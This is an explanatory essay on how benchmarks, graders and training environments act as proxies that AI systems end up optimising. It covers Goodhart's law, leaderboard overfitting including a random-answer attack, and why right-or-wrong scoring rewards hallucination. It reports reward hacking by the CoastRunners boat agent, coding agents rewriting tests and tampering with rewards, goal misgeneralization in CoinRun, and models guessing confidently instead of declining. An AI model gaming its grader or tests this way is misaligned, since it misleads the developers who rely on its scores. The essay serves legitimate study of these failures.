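# How developers' choices of benchmarks and training environments lead AI systems to optimise the wrong thing

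## Proxies, goals and the two loops that optimise them

An AI model is a large collection of numbers, called weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Developers train a model by running a program that adjusts the weights in small steps so that the outputs score better on some measure. They then use further measures to decide which version to keep and which to release. These measures almost never match exactly what the developers want. For example, a company may want an assistant that gives true and useful answers, but have to rely on measures such as the share of exam questions it gets right or how often users press a thumbs-up button. The *intended goal* is what the developers want the system to do or be, whether or not they can measure it, and a *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for that goal.

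Proxies take several forms. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that developers use to compare models. A *training environment* is a simulated setting, such as a video game, in which a model attempts tasks and earns scores used to update its weights. Both need a *grader*, the program, model or person that turns an attempt at a task into a score.

Developers use proxies because they cannot train on the goal itself. Training can require millions of scores, and no company can pay an expert to consider each attempt carefully. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that people's true preferences are expensive to collect, noisy and hard to observe, and that qualities such as truthfulness and safety are hard to define simply in code. Sometimes the proxy is also hard to measure and needs a proxy of its own. In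 *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) give the example of judging scientists. Nobody can write down what makes a good scientist, so institutions look at impact, and because impact is hard to measure too, they count citations.

Substituting a proxy for the goal often does no harm. A model that gets more exam questions right usually knows more. Problems arise when people or programs work hard to raise the score.

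### Goodhart's law

The best-known statement of that problem comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Money can be measured in several ways, and each country tended to pick the measure that had kept the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. In an encyclopedia entry on *Goodhart's law*, the economist Charles Goodhart recalled that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the measures the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He says he meant this as a "humorous, throwaway line" and that it rested on limited observation.

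Most people now quote a later wording of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." This wording appears in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on the auditing of British universities. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) credits Keith Hoskin, who wrote a year before Strathern, with the rewording and Strathern with popularising it. The later version is catchier and makes a stronger claim. Goodhart's "tend to" allows that some measures keep working after they become targets, and the mathematics of selection supports him.

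### The training loop and the development loop

Two processes optimise a proxy. One, the *training loop*, is automatic. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error, the model attempts a task, a grader returns a score called the reward, and a program adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward behaviour more likely. This cycle repeats many times.

In the *development loop*, people do the optimising. A team trains several versions of a model, keeps what scores well and drops the rest. It chooses data, environments, metrics and release candidates in the same way. The team is selecting on the proxy even if nobody adjusts the weights by hand and the benchmark never enters the training data. A company does this when it tries many private versions on a public leaderboard and publishes the one that scores highest.

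This human loop is a form of optimisation as well as measurement. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) models optimisation as keeping, out of all possible states of a system, only those whose proxy value exceeds a threshold. The model applies regardless of how the candidates were produced, so it covers both the human loop and the optimisation inside the computer.

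El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender system that shows a user some content, asks whether the user wants more or less of some quality, and adjusts its next recommendation to match. The user's taste drifts towards whatever the system has already shown. They drew 100,000 versions of the system at random, differing only in how far they adjust at each step, and scored them with a measure that underestimated the drift. Across the versions, score and true value had a correlation of 0.8, which most people would call a good proxy. Yet the version with the highest score, 61,099, had a true value of 986, while the best version had a true value of 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that such a simple example is not compelling evidence about practice, and the result depends on an error they deliberately built into the measure. But the simulation does show that choosing a system by its score can do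 this kind of damage even when no system has been trained to raise that score.

The development loop is much slower than the training loop, since a team might compare dozens of versions while training makes millions of small adjustments. But developers choose what the training loop optimises, so if they choose the wrong thing, the program will be trained to optimise it.

### The proxy gap and what it is not

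The *proxy gap* is the difference between a system's proxy score and how far it meets the intended goal. Wang and colleagues define it for a single output as true reward minus proxy reward, so an overrated answer has a negative gap. Whether the gap varies between candidates matters more than its sign, which is only a convention. A benchmark that overrates every model by exactly ten points still ranks them correctly, so selecting on it does no harm. If it overrates some models more than others, selection gives those models an unfair advantage.

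People confuse several related ideas with the proxy gap. Suppose a company wants a model that gives sound legal advice and tests it on 500 multiple-choice questions from a bar exam.

*Contamination* occurs when a test's questions and answers end up in the training data, for example through a web page that contains them. The model may then recite answers it could not have worked out. *Reward hacking* means getting a high score from a grader in a way its designers did not intend, such as by copying an answer key found in a folder on the test machine. Either will create a proxy gap, but the gap can exist without them.

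Suppose neither happened, but the company tried two hundred versions on the same 500 questions and kept the best. Some of the winner's lead is luck with those questions, and it does a little worse on 500 new ones from the same examiners. This is ordinary *overfitting* to a finite sample, and using more questions reduces it. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, call this estimation error and distinguish it from misspecification, where the objective itself differs from what the developer intended. The exam is misspecified because it provides four options, one of them correct, while real clients give confused accounts and leave out the important fact. A million new exam questions would not reveal that problem, since the model could answer all of them honestly and well.

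El-Mhamdi and Hoang count overfitting as an instance of Goodhart's law, and in a broad sense it is one, because the score on the sample is a proxy for the score on all such questions. The distinction is still useful in practice because testing on a fresh batch of the same kind of questions exposes overfitting but doesn't show whether they were the right kind of questions.

### Four mechanisms

Scott Garrabrant split Goodhart's law into four mechanisms in his blog post *Goodhart Taxonomy*, and he and David Manheim developed them in a later paper. The mechanisms often occur together.

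*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. Selecting for a high proxy value means selecting partly for the goal and partly for whatever error raised the proxy. Height helps in basketball, but Garrabrant notes that the best player at the time was only 6 feet 3 inches tall, and a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably not be as good. This effect occurs whenever the proxy and the goal differ at all, and Manheim and Garrabrant say that no choice of measure avoids it.

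*Extremal* Goodhart happens when selection reaches a region where the usual relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. A basketball scout who learned from ordinary players that taller is better would have ranked Robert Wadlow first. Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, owed his height to a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) consider extremal Goodhart harder to anticipate than the regressional kind, because behaviour can look fine under weak optimisation and then change sharply as optimisation gets stronger.

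In *causal* Goodhart, someone raises the proxy by some means other than advancing the goal. Garrabrant wrote that he could not think of a good AI example, but Gao, Schulman and Hilton later gave one in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). If informative answers tend to be both long and good, a reward model (a model trained to predict how people would rate an answer) may learn to treat length as a sign of quality. Optimising against it then yields longer answers that are no better.

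Garrabrant adds a test for causal Goodhart, which disappears if one only picks among existing options. Development teams do this when they choose the highest-scoring of ten finished models, since the choice changes none of them. They also rewrite training data so that the next model scores higher, which is an intervention and exposes them to the causal problem as well.

*Adversarial* Goodhart needs a second party with its own aims. In a story that Manheim and Garrabrant repeat with due suspicion, the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. The story fits reinforcement learning fairly well, because the designer rewards a proxy and the learner finds its own way to earn the reward. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton thought their models were too weak to actively manipulate a proxy, but in 2026 Wang and colleagues listed test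 rewriting and reward tampering as typical patterns among AI agents that write code and use tools.

### The noise case in numbers

The regressional mechanism is simple enough to calculate. Let

score = true value + error

and suppose that true values across many candidate models follow a normal bell curve with average 0 and variance 1 (variance is a measure of spread). The error also follows a bell curve with average 0, has variance s², and is independent of the true value. The scores then have variance 1 + s². Real differences between models account for a fraction 1/(1 + s²) of that spread. For bell curves, the same fraction gives the expected true value behind any particular score.

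So a model that scores 2 has an expected true value of 2/(1 + s²). With s = 0.5, that is 2/1.25, or 1.6. With s = 1, where noise is as large as the real differences, it is 1.0, so on average half of the score is luck.

The measure is unbiased, meaning its errors average zero over all the models. Among the models that scored 2, however, the average error is positive, because lucky errors helped them reach that score. The overstatement also grows with the score. At s = 0.5, a model that scores 4 has an expected true value of 3.2, an overstatement of 0.8, compared with 0.4 for a model that scores 2.

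Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that the same shrinkage applies to the whole group above a high cut-off, and they extend the result to errors that depend on the true value. If better models also tend to have errors that favour them, the shrinkage is somewhat greater. With s = 0.5 and a covariance of 0.25 between error and true value, their formula gives an expected true value of about 1.43 for a score of 2, instead of 1.6.

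With only this kind of noise, as Garrabrant notes, the highest scorer is still the best pick, and harder selection still finds better models. However, the winner's score overstates how good it is. His solution is to choose with one proxy and evaluate the choice with a second, whose errors are independent of the first's. This is the idea behind a *held-out evaluation*, a test that developers use neither for training nor for choosing between versions.

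As selection for high scores gets stricter, the correlation between score and true value within the selected group falls towards zero, although El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that it falls extremely slowly when errors are normally distributed. The group as a whole keeps improving, but the score becomes a worse guide to differences within it. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this combination benign Goodhart.

### Heavy-tailed error

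Everything so far assumes a bell curve, under which huge errors almost never occur. In heavy-tailed distributions, such as that of personal wealth, extreme values are rare but common enough to matter.

Suppose a grader has an obscure bug that gives one version of a system in a thousand a bonus, whatever its quality, and the size of the bonus varies widely. A team that keeps the highest-scoring of ten versions will probably never notice the bug. If the team chooses from a million versions instead, it will end up with whichever one received the largest bonus, and that version's quality will be about average.

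Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove this in general form. In their setup, each candidate's score is its true value plus an independent error, and only candidates scoring above a threshold are kept. If the error has a heavy tail, sufficiently heavier than the true value's, the expected true value of the kept candidates falls back to the population average as the threshold rises. If the error has a light enough tail and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value rises without bound. They show that the error's tail also matters in a common form of reinforcement learning, in which a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. With heavy-tailed error, some models receive enormous reward while barely differing from the starting model and being no more useful.

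As selection approaches that limit, it can stop helping or even do harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang consider true values between 0 and 1. With exponentially distributed errors, a borderline case, the expected true value rises and then stays flat however hard one selects, which they call weak Goodhart. With heavier power-law errors, it rises, peaks and then drops sharply, so a less selective team would have done better. They call this strong Goodhart. They also construct a worse case, in which the largest errors cluster on the worst candidates and the expected true value falls without limit.

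They also derive a rule of thumb for how selective one can safely be when tails are heavy. With a correlation of 0.9 between score and goal, keeping less than about the top 49 percent can backfire. At 0.99 the figure is about 14 percent, and safely keeping only the top 1 percent requires a correlation of 0.99995. These figures do not hold everywhere. In another of their settings, where true values also have a tail, the harm began only when selecting about one in four million, while the rule would have put that point near one in 256.

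The answer therefore depends on the tail of the error, which developers seldom know. Maier and colleagues conclude that because nobody can locate the breaking point beforehand, developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on how hard they optimise, and they hold that the strong form is plausibly the default. Their case for that default is an argument from ignorance about the error, and the one direct measurement here is evidence against it. Kwa and colleagues examined two openly available reward models and found scores mostly consistent with light tails. When they searched for text that would earn extremely high reward, they found only modest gains. They add that their proofs for the good case assume an error independent of the true value, which real errors probably are not. Reward models are also only one kind of grader, and a program that checks files or counts points can have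 the kind of flaw that the imaginary bug represents.

### A boat race and a coin

Two older demonstrations, published in 2016 and 2021, show the problem in small game-playing agents. The designers picked the wrong score in one, and the right score but the wrong levels in the other.

In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. Most people would say the point of the game is to finish the race quickly, but it gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The team assumed the score would reflect finishing, included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games, and then trained an agent on it.

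The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap so that the targets had just reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and drove the wrong way. Its average score was still 20 percent higher than that of human players, so someone who saw only the benchmark results would have concluded that it raced better than humans.

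The agent didn't exploit a bug. The game's rules awarded those points, but the team was wrong about what they meant. The team's belief was roughly true for human players, who mostly try to finish and pick up targets on the way. Clark and Amodei suggested letting the agent imitate human players or having people rate its play, both of which would bring that human tendency back in. They thought a very small amount of such feedback might have been enough, though they report no test of it.

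*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, the game in the later case, to measure generalisation well. It is a simple platform game with a practically endless supply of computer-generated levels, designed so that an agent could not succeed by memorising them. The agent starts at the far left, the coin lies at the far right, and obstacles stand between them. Collecting the coin is the only source of reward, which seems a sound way to specify the goal.

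In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on game levels where running to the right-hand end always got the coin. The agent therefore received the same rewards whether it was aiming for the coin or for the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent dodged obstacles as skilfully as before, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this *goal misgeneralization*, where an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but does not pursue the intended goal.

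Counting only how often the agent got the coin could have hidden the problem, because an agent that isn't seeking the coin can still pick it up in passing. When *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels, the agent still got the moved coin in 59.13 percent of levels. A baseline agent, included to show how often a coin is picked up in passing, got it in 55.50 percent. The small difference may only reflect skill at staying alive.

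Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for the coin in the test, and more random placement helped further. Shah and colleagues (2022) got a similar result in *Goal Misgeneralization*. They scattered the coins over only the rightmost fifth of each level, and the agent then coped with coins anywhere.

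The levels varied in layout and difficulty, but the designers always placed the coin by the right-hand wall, so training did not separate the two. How much variety is needed depends on the task. In a maze game where the reward was a piece of cheese, originally always in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese within gradually larger regions around that corner. The agent kept relying on the corner until the region was quite large.

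## Image classification and Kaggle: shared test sets that held up

In the 2010s, researchers who built image classifiers, programs that name what a picture shows, competed on a few public benchmarks. On ImageNet, a model chooses among a thousand labels for each photograph. CIFAR-10 uses tiny pictures in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks. Anyone could download the test images and check new designs against them as often as they liked. In theory, this repeated testing could have made the scores almost worthless, but researchers who checked in 2019 found that it had done little harm. The case belongs to an earlier period, when each model did one task and builders mostly trained their models on the same fixed data. It is still a useful example of developers relying on one proxy for years without the usual bad results.

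### How scores leak a test

In the bar-exam example, overfitting came from picking the best of many finished versions. It can get worse when a team uses the scores of earlier versions to design each new one, because the changes that raised the score by luck accumulate. Researchers call this *adaptive overfitting*.

How bad it can get depends on the number of test items, n, and the number of models, k. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, give the standard results, which leave out constant factors. If developers fix all k models before seeing any score, the largest error among the scores is about √(ln k / n). If they choose each model after seeing earlier scores, the error can reach about √(k/n). For 10,000 test items and 1,000 models:

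- models fixed in advance: √(6.9/10,000) ≈ 0.026, or 2.6 percentage points
- models chosen after seeing scores: √(1,000/10,000) ≈ 0.32, or 32 percentage points

With a million models the first figure rises only to 3.7 points. The second goes far past 100, so it no longer guarantees anything.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe a simple way to produce the larger kind of error. Take a test with yes-or-no answers. An attacker submits many lists of random answers and keeps every list that scores above half. For each item, the attacker's final answer is the majority vote of the lists kept. Each of those lists was slightly lucky on this particular test, and the vote adds the luck together. With 10,000 items and 1,000 random lists, the final answers would get about 57 percent of the test right and 50 percent of any new items. The best single random list would get only about 51.6 percent.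 (The gap of 7 points is smaller than 32 because of the missing constants.)

Many researchers combine the models that happened to score well, though no honest researcher submits random answers. Mania and colleagues point out that combining models this way resembles the damaging strategy.

### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, looked for this damage by making new test sets with the original methods. The creators of CIFAR-10 had paid students to label images from a larger collection, Tiny Images, so two graduate students on the new team took on the labelling role and helped build a set of 2,000 new images from the same collection. For ImageNet, the team searched the photo site Flickr for photos uploaded at around the same time as the originals. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace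 for small tasks, then selected the ones that showed the right object. The resulting test set had 10,000 images.

The team then ran about a decade's worth of published models on the old and new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. The order of the models hardly changed, as some of the results of Recht and colleagues show:

| Benchmark | Model | Old accuracy (%) | New accuracy (%) | Old rank | New rank |
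|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AutoAugment PyramidNet | 98.4 | 95.5 | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | cudaconvnet | 88.5 | 77.5 | 30 | 30 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | NASNet-A Large | 82.5 | 72.2 | 4 | 1 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 64 | 64 |

Later models tended to lose less accuracy on the new test images than earlier models did. If years of tuning had mainly fitted models to the old images, the later models should have lost the most, since they came after the most tuning. On CIFAR-10, the new accuracy was roughly 1.69 times the old accuracy minus 72.7. Two models that scored 85 and 95 percent on the old test would therefore score about 71 and 88 on the new one, widening the lead from 10 points to 17. On ImageNet, the multiplier was 1.11.

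Every model did worse on the new images, and chance could account for only about one point in either direction on 10,000 images. Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder, and they showed that a small change in how images are selected can matter a lot. At least ten workers had looked at each candidate photograph, so the team knew what share of them had selected it as an example of its class. The team built three ImageNet test sets from the same pool of photographs, all correctly labelled. When the average share was 93 percent, models scored about 2 points higher than on the original test. At 85 percent they scored about 3 points lower, and at 73 percent, in the set used for the main results, about 12 points lower. That 14-point difference is about as large as the spread in scores among the convolutional networks (the standard design for image models) that came after AlexNet.

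The selection rate doesn't fully explain the large drop in accuracy. Workers selected the original test images 71 percent of the time, close to the 73 percent for the new set that produced the drop, so something else must have made the new images harder for the models. On CIFAR-10, the new images did not seem much harder for people.

The evidence is strong against severe overfitting but weaker against mild overfitting. Harder images can widen good models' lead, which can hide a small loss of accuracy from tuning. Recht and colleagues also accept that tuning might have lowered every model's accuracy by about the same amount, which their method could not detect. Separating the effect of tuning from that of harder images would require a second test exactly as hard as the first.

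### Kaggle's hidden scores

Kaggle, a website that has hosted machine-learning competitions since 2010, routinely creates such tests. It divides the test set into a public part and a private part, usually at random, so neither should be systematically harder. Contestants submit answers for the whole set and should not know which items are in which part. During the contest, Kaggle shows them their scores on the public part. When the contest ends, it reveals the scores on the private part, which decide the winner.

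*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared public and private leaderboard scores across 120 classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. In the 34 contests scored by accuracy, the average difference was mostly within 2 percentage points and went in both directions about equally. Five contests had larger differences. One had not split its test data properly at random, three had very small test sets, and one had about 4,000 recordings from only seven people.

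The evidence against overfitting was slightly weaker among the top tenth of submissions, where overfitting would matter most. In one popular contest to predict which insurance policies customers would buy, the public score overstated the private one by about a point. In the four largest contests, large differences between the two scores were generally more common than luck alone would produce, especially among the top submissions. However, this comparison treated submissions as independent, when many contestants use the same software. Some overfitting probably occurred, but its effect was small even in contests with up to 35,000 submissions. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test items as a reasonable minimum to protect against overfitting.

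The analysis compared scores and deliberately left out changes in rank. When many teams have almost the same score, a tiny random difference can move one of them many places, so a change in rank is little evidence of overfitting.

Kaggle's rules may also have helped to produce this result. Contestants know that the hidden score decides the prize, so they have a reason not to chase the public one, though some still do. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) reports that in a contest to detect signs of the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, the team in first place on the public leaderboard fell to eighth on the private one. The team said it had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise the public score. A company that advertises its result on a public benchmark usually faces no second, hidden score.

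Small tests remain a concern. By 2024, ARC Prize, a competition built around abstract puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026). Its organisers acknowledged the risk of overfitting. With that many scores on so few tasks, even the formula for models fixed in advance gives an error of about 30 percentage points.

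### Why the damage stayed small

Part of the explanation may be that the models were similar. Mania and colleagues took 66 ImageNet models and measured how often each pair were both right or both wrong about an image. The average was 85 percent, compared with the 62 percent expected if the models had made their mistakes independently. When two models fail on the same images, a test set that happens to favour one will usually favour the other, so trying the second gives a developer little extra chance of a lucky score. For models fixed in advance, the team calculated that this similarity lets developers safely test about four times as many models. That is too small an effect to explain the whole gap between 2.6 and 32 points. Their result for models chosen after seeing scores also needs further assumptions about how similar those models are.

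Another explanation is that researchers ignore most of what the scores could tell them. Blum and Hardt built this idea into a leaderboard, which they call the Ladder. The organiser picks a step size, say one percentage point, and then handles each submission as follows:

1. Compute the submission's accuracy on the hidden answers.
2. Compare it with the best accuracy published so far for that contestant.
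3. If it is higher by more than one step, round it to the nearest step and publish it as the new best.
4. Otherwise, show the old best again.

Suppose a contestant's published best is 80 percent. A submission that scores 80.4 gets the answer 80. One that scores 81.3 gets 81, which becomes the new best. A later submission at 81.9 also gets 81, because it hasn't gained a full step. The contestant cannot tell whether a failed attempt was slightly better or much worse than the last one, so the answers provide little information for the random-list attack.

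With steps of one point, the leaderboard can rise at most about a hundred times, however many submissions arrive. The proof relies on this limit, because it restricts how many histories a contestant could see and therefore how many models those histories could lead to. Blum and Hardt show that the error of the best published score is at most about (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3), again ignoring constants. For 10,000 items, that is 12 points with 1,000 submissions and 13 with a million. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, added randomness to make the error shrink faster as the number of test items grows. The protection depends on each contestant having one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the test data needed to guarantee a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a contestant holds.

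Blum and Hardt also tested a version of the Ladder that sets the step size automatically, by checking whether an improvement is large compared with the random variation between two submissions. They used random lists of answers to attack both this version and Kaggle's ordinary scoring on a simulated test with 4,000 public answers. Kaggle's scoring soon gave a strongly inflated result, while the Ladder's error stayed small. They then replayed 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality, and the Ladder gave almost the same ranking as Kaggle had. Because there had been little overfitting in that contest, the replay shows that the Ladder does no harm to an ordinary competition, but the evidence that it protects against inflated scores comes from the simulated attack.

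ImageNet did not use the Ladder, which reports a new score only when a model clearly beats the previous best, but researchers may have behaved as if it did. In a race for first place, such improvements are what count. Blum and Hardt note that if researchers use the test set only to check for them, and drop whatever fails, they are in effect following the Ladder themselves. Comparing two models on the same images also cancels much of the chance error they share, so their ranking can be more reliable than either score.

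Recht and colleagues found little in their data to favour either explanation, and Mania and colleagues expect that several explanations work together. Which is right matters for a team that runs an automatic search over thousands of designs and uses every small change in the score. That team would lose the protection that comes from ignoring feedback, though it might keep the protection that comes from similar models.

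### Rankings and scores

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, co-inventor of the Ladder, has drawn a broader lesson from these results. In his book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2026), he argues that the main scientific product of benchmarks is the ranking of models, rather than the measurement of any one model. He also makes this case in a Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems article with the same title. A Quanta Magazine interview, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), introduces him as someone who considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable.

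His evidence goes beyond rebuilt test sets. Models that do better on CIFAR-10 mostly do better on ImageNet, and models that do better on ImageNet tend to do better on many other image datasets. *ImageNot* (2024) provides the most demanding check. It introduced a dataset of noisy web images that matches ImageNet in size but was made to differ from it as much as possible in other ways. When the main model designs of the ImageNet era were trained on it from scratch, they ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Their accuracy can still change between datasets, even similar ones, as the 11-point drops on the rebuilt ImageNet test had already shown.

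So a developer could rely on ImageNet scores to choose the better of two image models. But a score of 83 percent did not mean that a model would label 83 percent of everyday photographs correctly, or that it could see as well as a person.

Hardt gives reasons to doubt that language models will be as easy to rank. The designs in the *ImageNot* experiment all learned from the same images, but companies train language models on different and mostly undisclosed collections of text. One model may have seen far more material resembling the test than another, and may therefore beat a model that is better in general. He proposes training every model briefly on the same examples of the task before testing it.

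Language models also do many tasks, so benchmarks often combine many results into one ranking, which can make the ranking unstable. Suppose a benchmark ranks models by their average place on three tasks. Model A beats model B on the first two tasks and loses on the third, so A leads. If two weak models join the benchmark and come last on the first two tasks but between B and A on the third, A's places become first, first and fourth. B's remain second, second and first, so B now leads, although neither A nor B has changed. Hardt reports that adding weak models to popular benchmarks can reorder the top contenders in this way.

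Hardt's last concern is that people are running out of ways to check models whose knowledge exceeds their own. Developers can use one model to grade another, but these graders favour their own answers. Statistical methods can correct this bias using a small number of human-checked answers. But when the model under test is at least as good as the grader, he says even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human-checked answers would.

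### GSM1k: new questions for language models

Recht's experiment has a counterpart for language models. GSM8K is a public benchmark of school maths word problems, and by 2024 its questions had been online long enough to end up in training data. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) tested a range of models on both GSM8K and GSM1k, a set of newly written problems in the same style, matched to GSM8K on features such as how often people solved them.

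The results were less uniform than those for ImageNet. Several families of models did consistently worse on the new problems than on GSM8K, while many of the strongest models of the time showed little or no drop. If the new problems had just been harder, the strongest models should have dropped too. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K's questions also tended to drop more, which suggests partial memorisation. The models that dropped could still solve many unseen problems, so their scores reflected some real skill. But because GSM8K overstated the ability of some families more than others, it could rank models in the wrong order, which the image benchmarks had rarely done.

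## Right-or-wrong scoring and confident false answers

GSM8K, like most tests of language models, gives one point for a right answer and zero for anything else. A model that replies "I don't know" gets the same score as a model that makes up a wrong answer. Writing new questions does not fix this problem, because it comes from the scoring.

Researchers call a plausible but false statement from a language model a *hallucination*. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. On a test that scores answers only as right or wrong, a blind guess at a birthday earns about 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing.

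The difference adds up over thousands of questions. In a blog post about the paper, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the company compared two of its own models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| Model | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Declined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 |
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 |

By accuracy, o4-mini wins by two points. It also gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

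Kalai and his co-authors offer separate explanations for why newly trained models hallucinate and why later training has not got rid of hallucinations, and only the second explanation concerns benchmarks.

### How pretraining produces errors

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, a stage called *pretraining*. Kalai and colleagues argue that the resulting model would state some falsehoods even if every sentence in the collection were true.

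Their proof turns the model into a true-or-false classifier. Take a mixture of statements, half of them true ones from the training distribution and half random false ones. Count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain cut-off. The share of statements that this method gets wrong then sets a floor under the model's own error rate:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (valid answers / false answers) − δ

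For birthdays the middle term is tiny, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures how badly *calibrated* the model is. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match frequencies. For example, when a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70 percent chance of rain, it rains 70 percent of the time. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by rescaling its probabilities.

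So a pretrained model will make errors wherever it cannot tell true statements from false ones. Birthdays are an example, since nobody can work out one person's birthday from other people's. The paper borrows Alan Turing's method of using the share of a sample that appears only once as a good estimate of how much the sample has missed. If 20 percent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, the model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gave an earlier form of this result, which did not cover questions put to the model or the option of saying "I don't know".

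The theorem applies to calibrated models that have just finished pretraining, and it does not make hallucination inevitable. A program that used a table of known answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. Developers could train a model after pretraining to behave more like that program, and the second claim is about why they have only partly done so.

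### How evaluations preserve errors

The second argument has five steps:

1. After pretraining, a model is still unsure of many facts, and developers have methods that make it guess less.
2. Most leading benchmarks give one point for a right answer and zero for everything else.
3. Under that rule, an answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, and abstaining scores 0. Guessing wins whenever p is above zero.
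4. Developers choose data, algorithms and models by these scores.
5. Methods that make a model abstain therefore look like a step backwards, and guessing survives.

Kalai and his co-authors surveyed ten benchmarks from prominent leaderboards in mid-2025. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". These included GPQA and MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice tests), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many fields). The exception was WildBench, where a language model marks replies to real users out of ten. Under its instructions, a fair reply with some factual errors gets 5 or 6 and a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, so a model that admits it doesn't know may still score below one that partly invents an answer.

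The survey is small, and the larger collections behind some of these leaderboards do contain tests that credit "I don't know", but those tests seldom supply the headline numbers. The paper therefore proposes changing how the main benchmarks are scored rather than relying on extra hallucination tests, because a cautious model might do well on one of those tests and still do poorly on all the others.

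### A penalty for wrong answers

Suppose a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. A model with probability p of being right expects

p − (1 − p)L

from answering. This is positive only when p > L/(1 + L). To set the break-even point at a chosen confidence t, solve t = L/(1 + L), which gives L = t/(1 − t). With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for this case, and its 2026 successor has the correct figure.)

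If a model is 30 percent confident in its answer, guessing has an expected score of 0.3 under the usual rule. Under the new rule, which deducts 3 points for a wrong answer, the expected score is 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8. Abstaining scores 0 under both rules.

| Threshold t | Penalty L | Expected score at 30% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (usual rule) | 0 | +0.3 | +0.8 |
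| 0.5 | 1 | −0.4 | +0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.8 | +0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.0 | −1.0 |

Some school exams have long deducted marks for wrong answers, and hallucination researchers have used penalties before. The paper adds the idea of stating the threshold in the question itself. Without it, a model has to answer without knowing how heavily errors are penalised, and whether a cautious or a bold model does better will depend on the hidden penalty. If the question states the threshold, a single model could be the best at every threshold.

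If each wrong answer in OpenAI's comparison loses one point, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4 per hundred questions and o4-mini scores −51. This reverses their order, although a model that declined every question would have beaten both by scoring 0. Neither model was told of any penalty when it took the test.

### How a published score reaches a model

The fourth step is the weakest in the argument. Running a benchmark after training doesn't change a model's weights, so any influence has to come through the development loop. OpenAI concedes in its post that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations".

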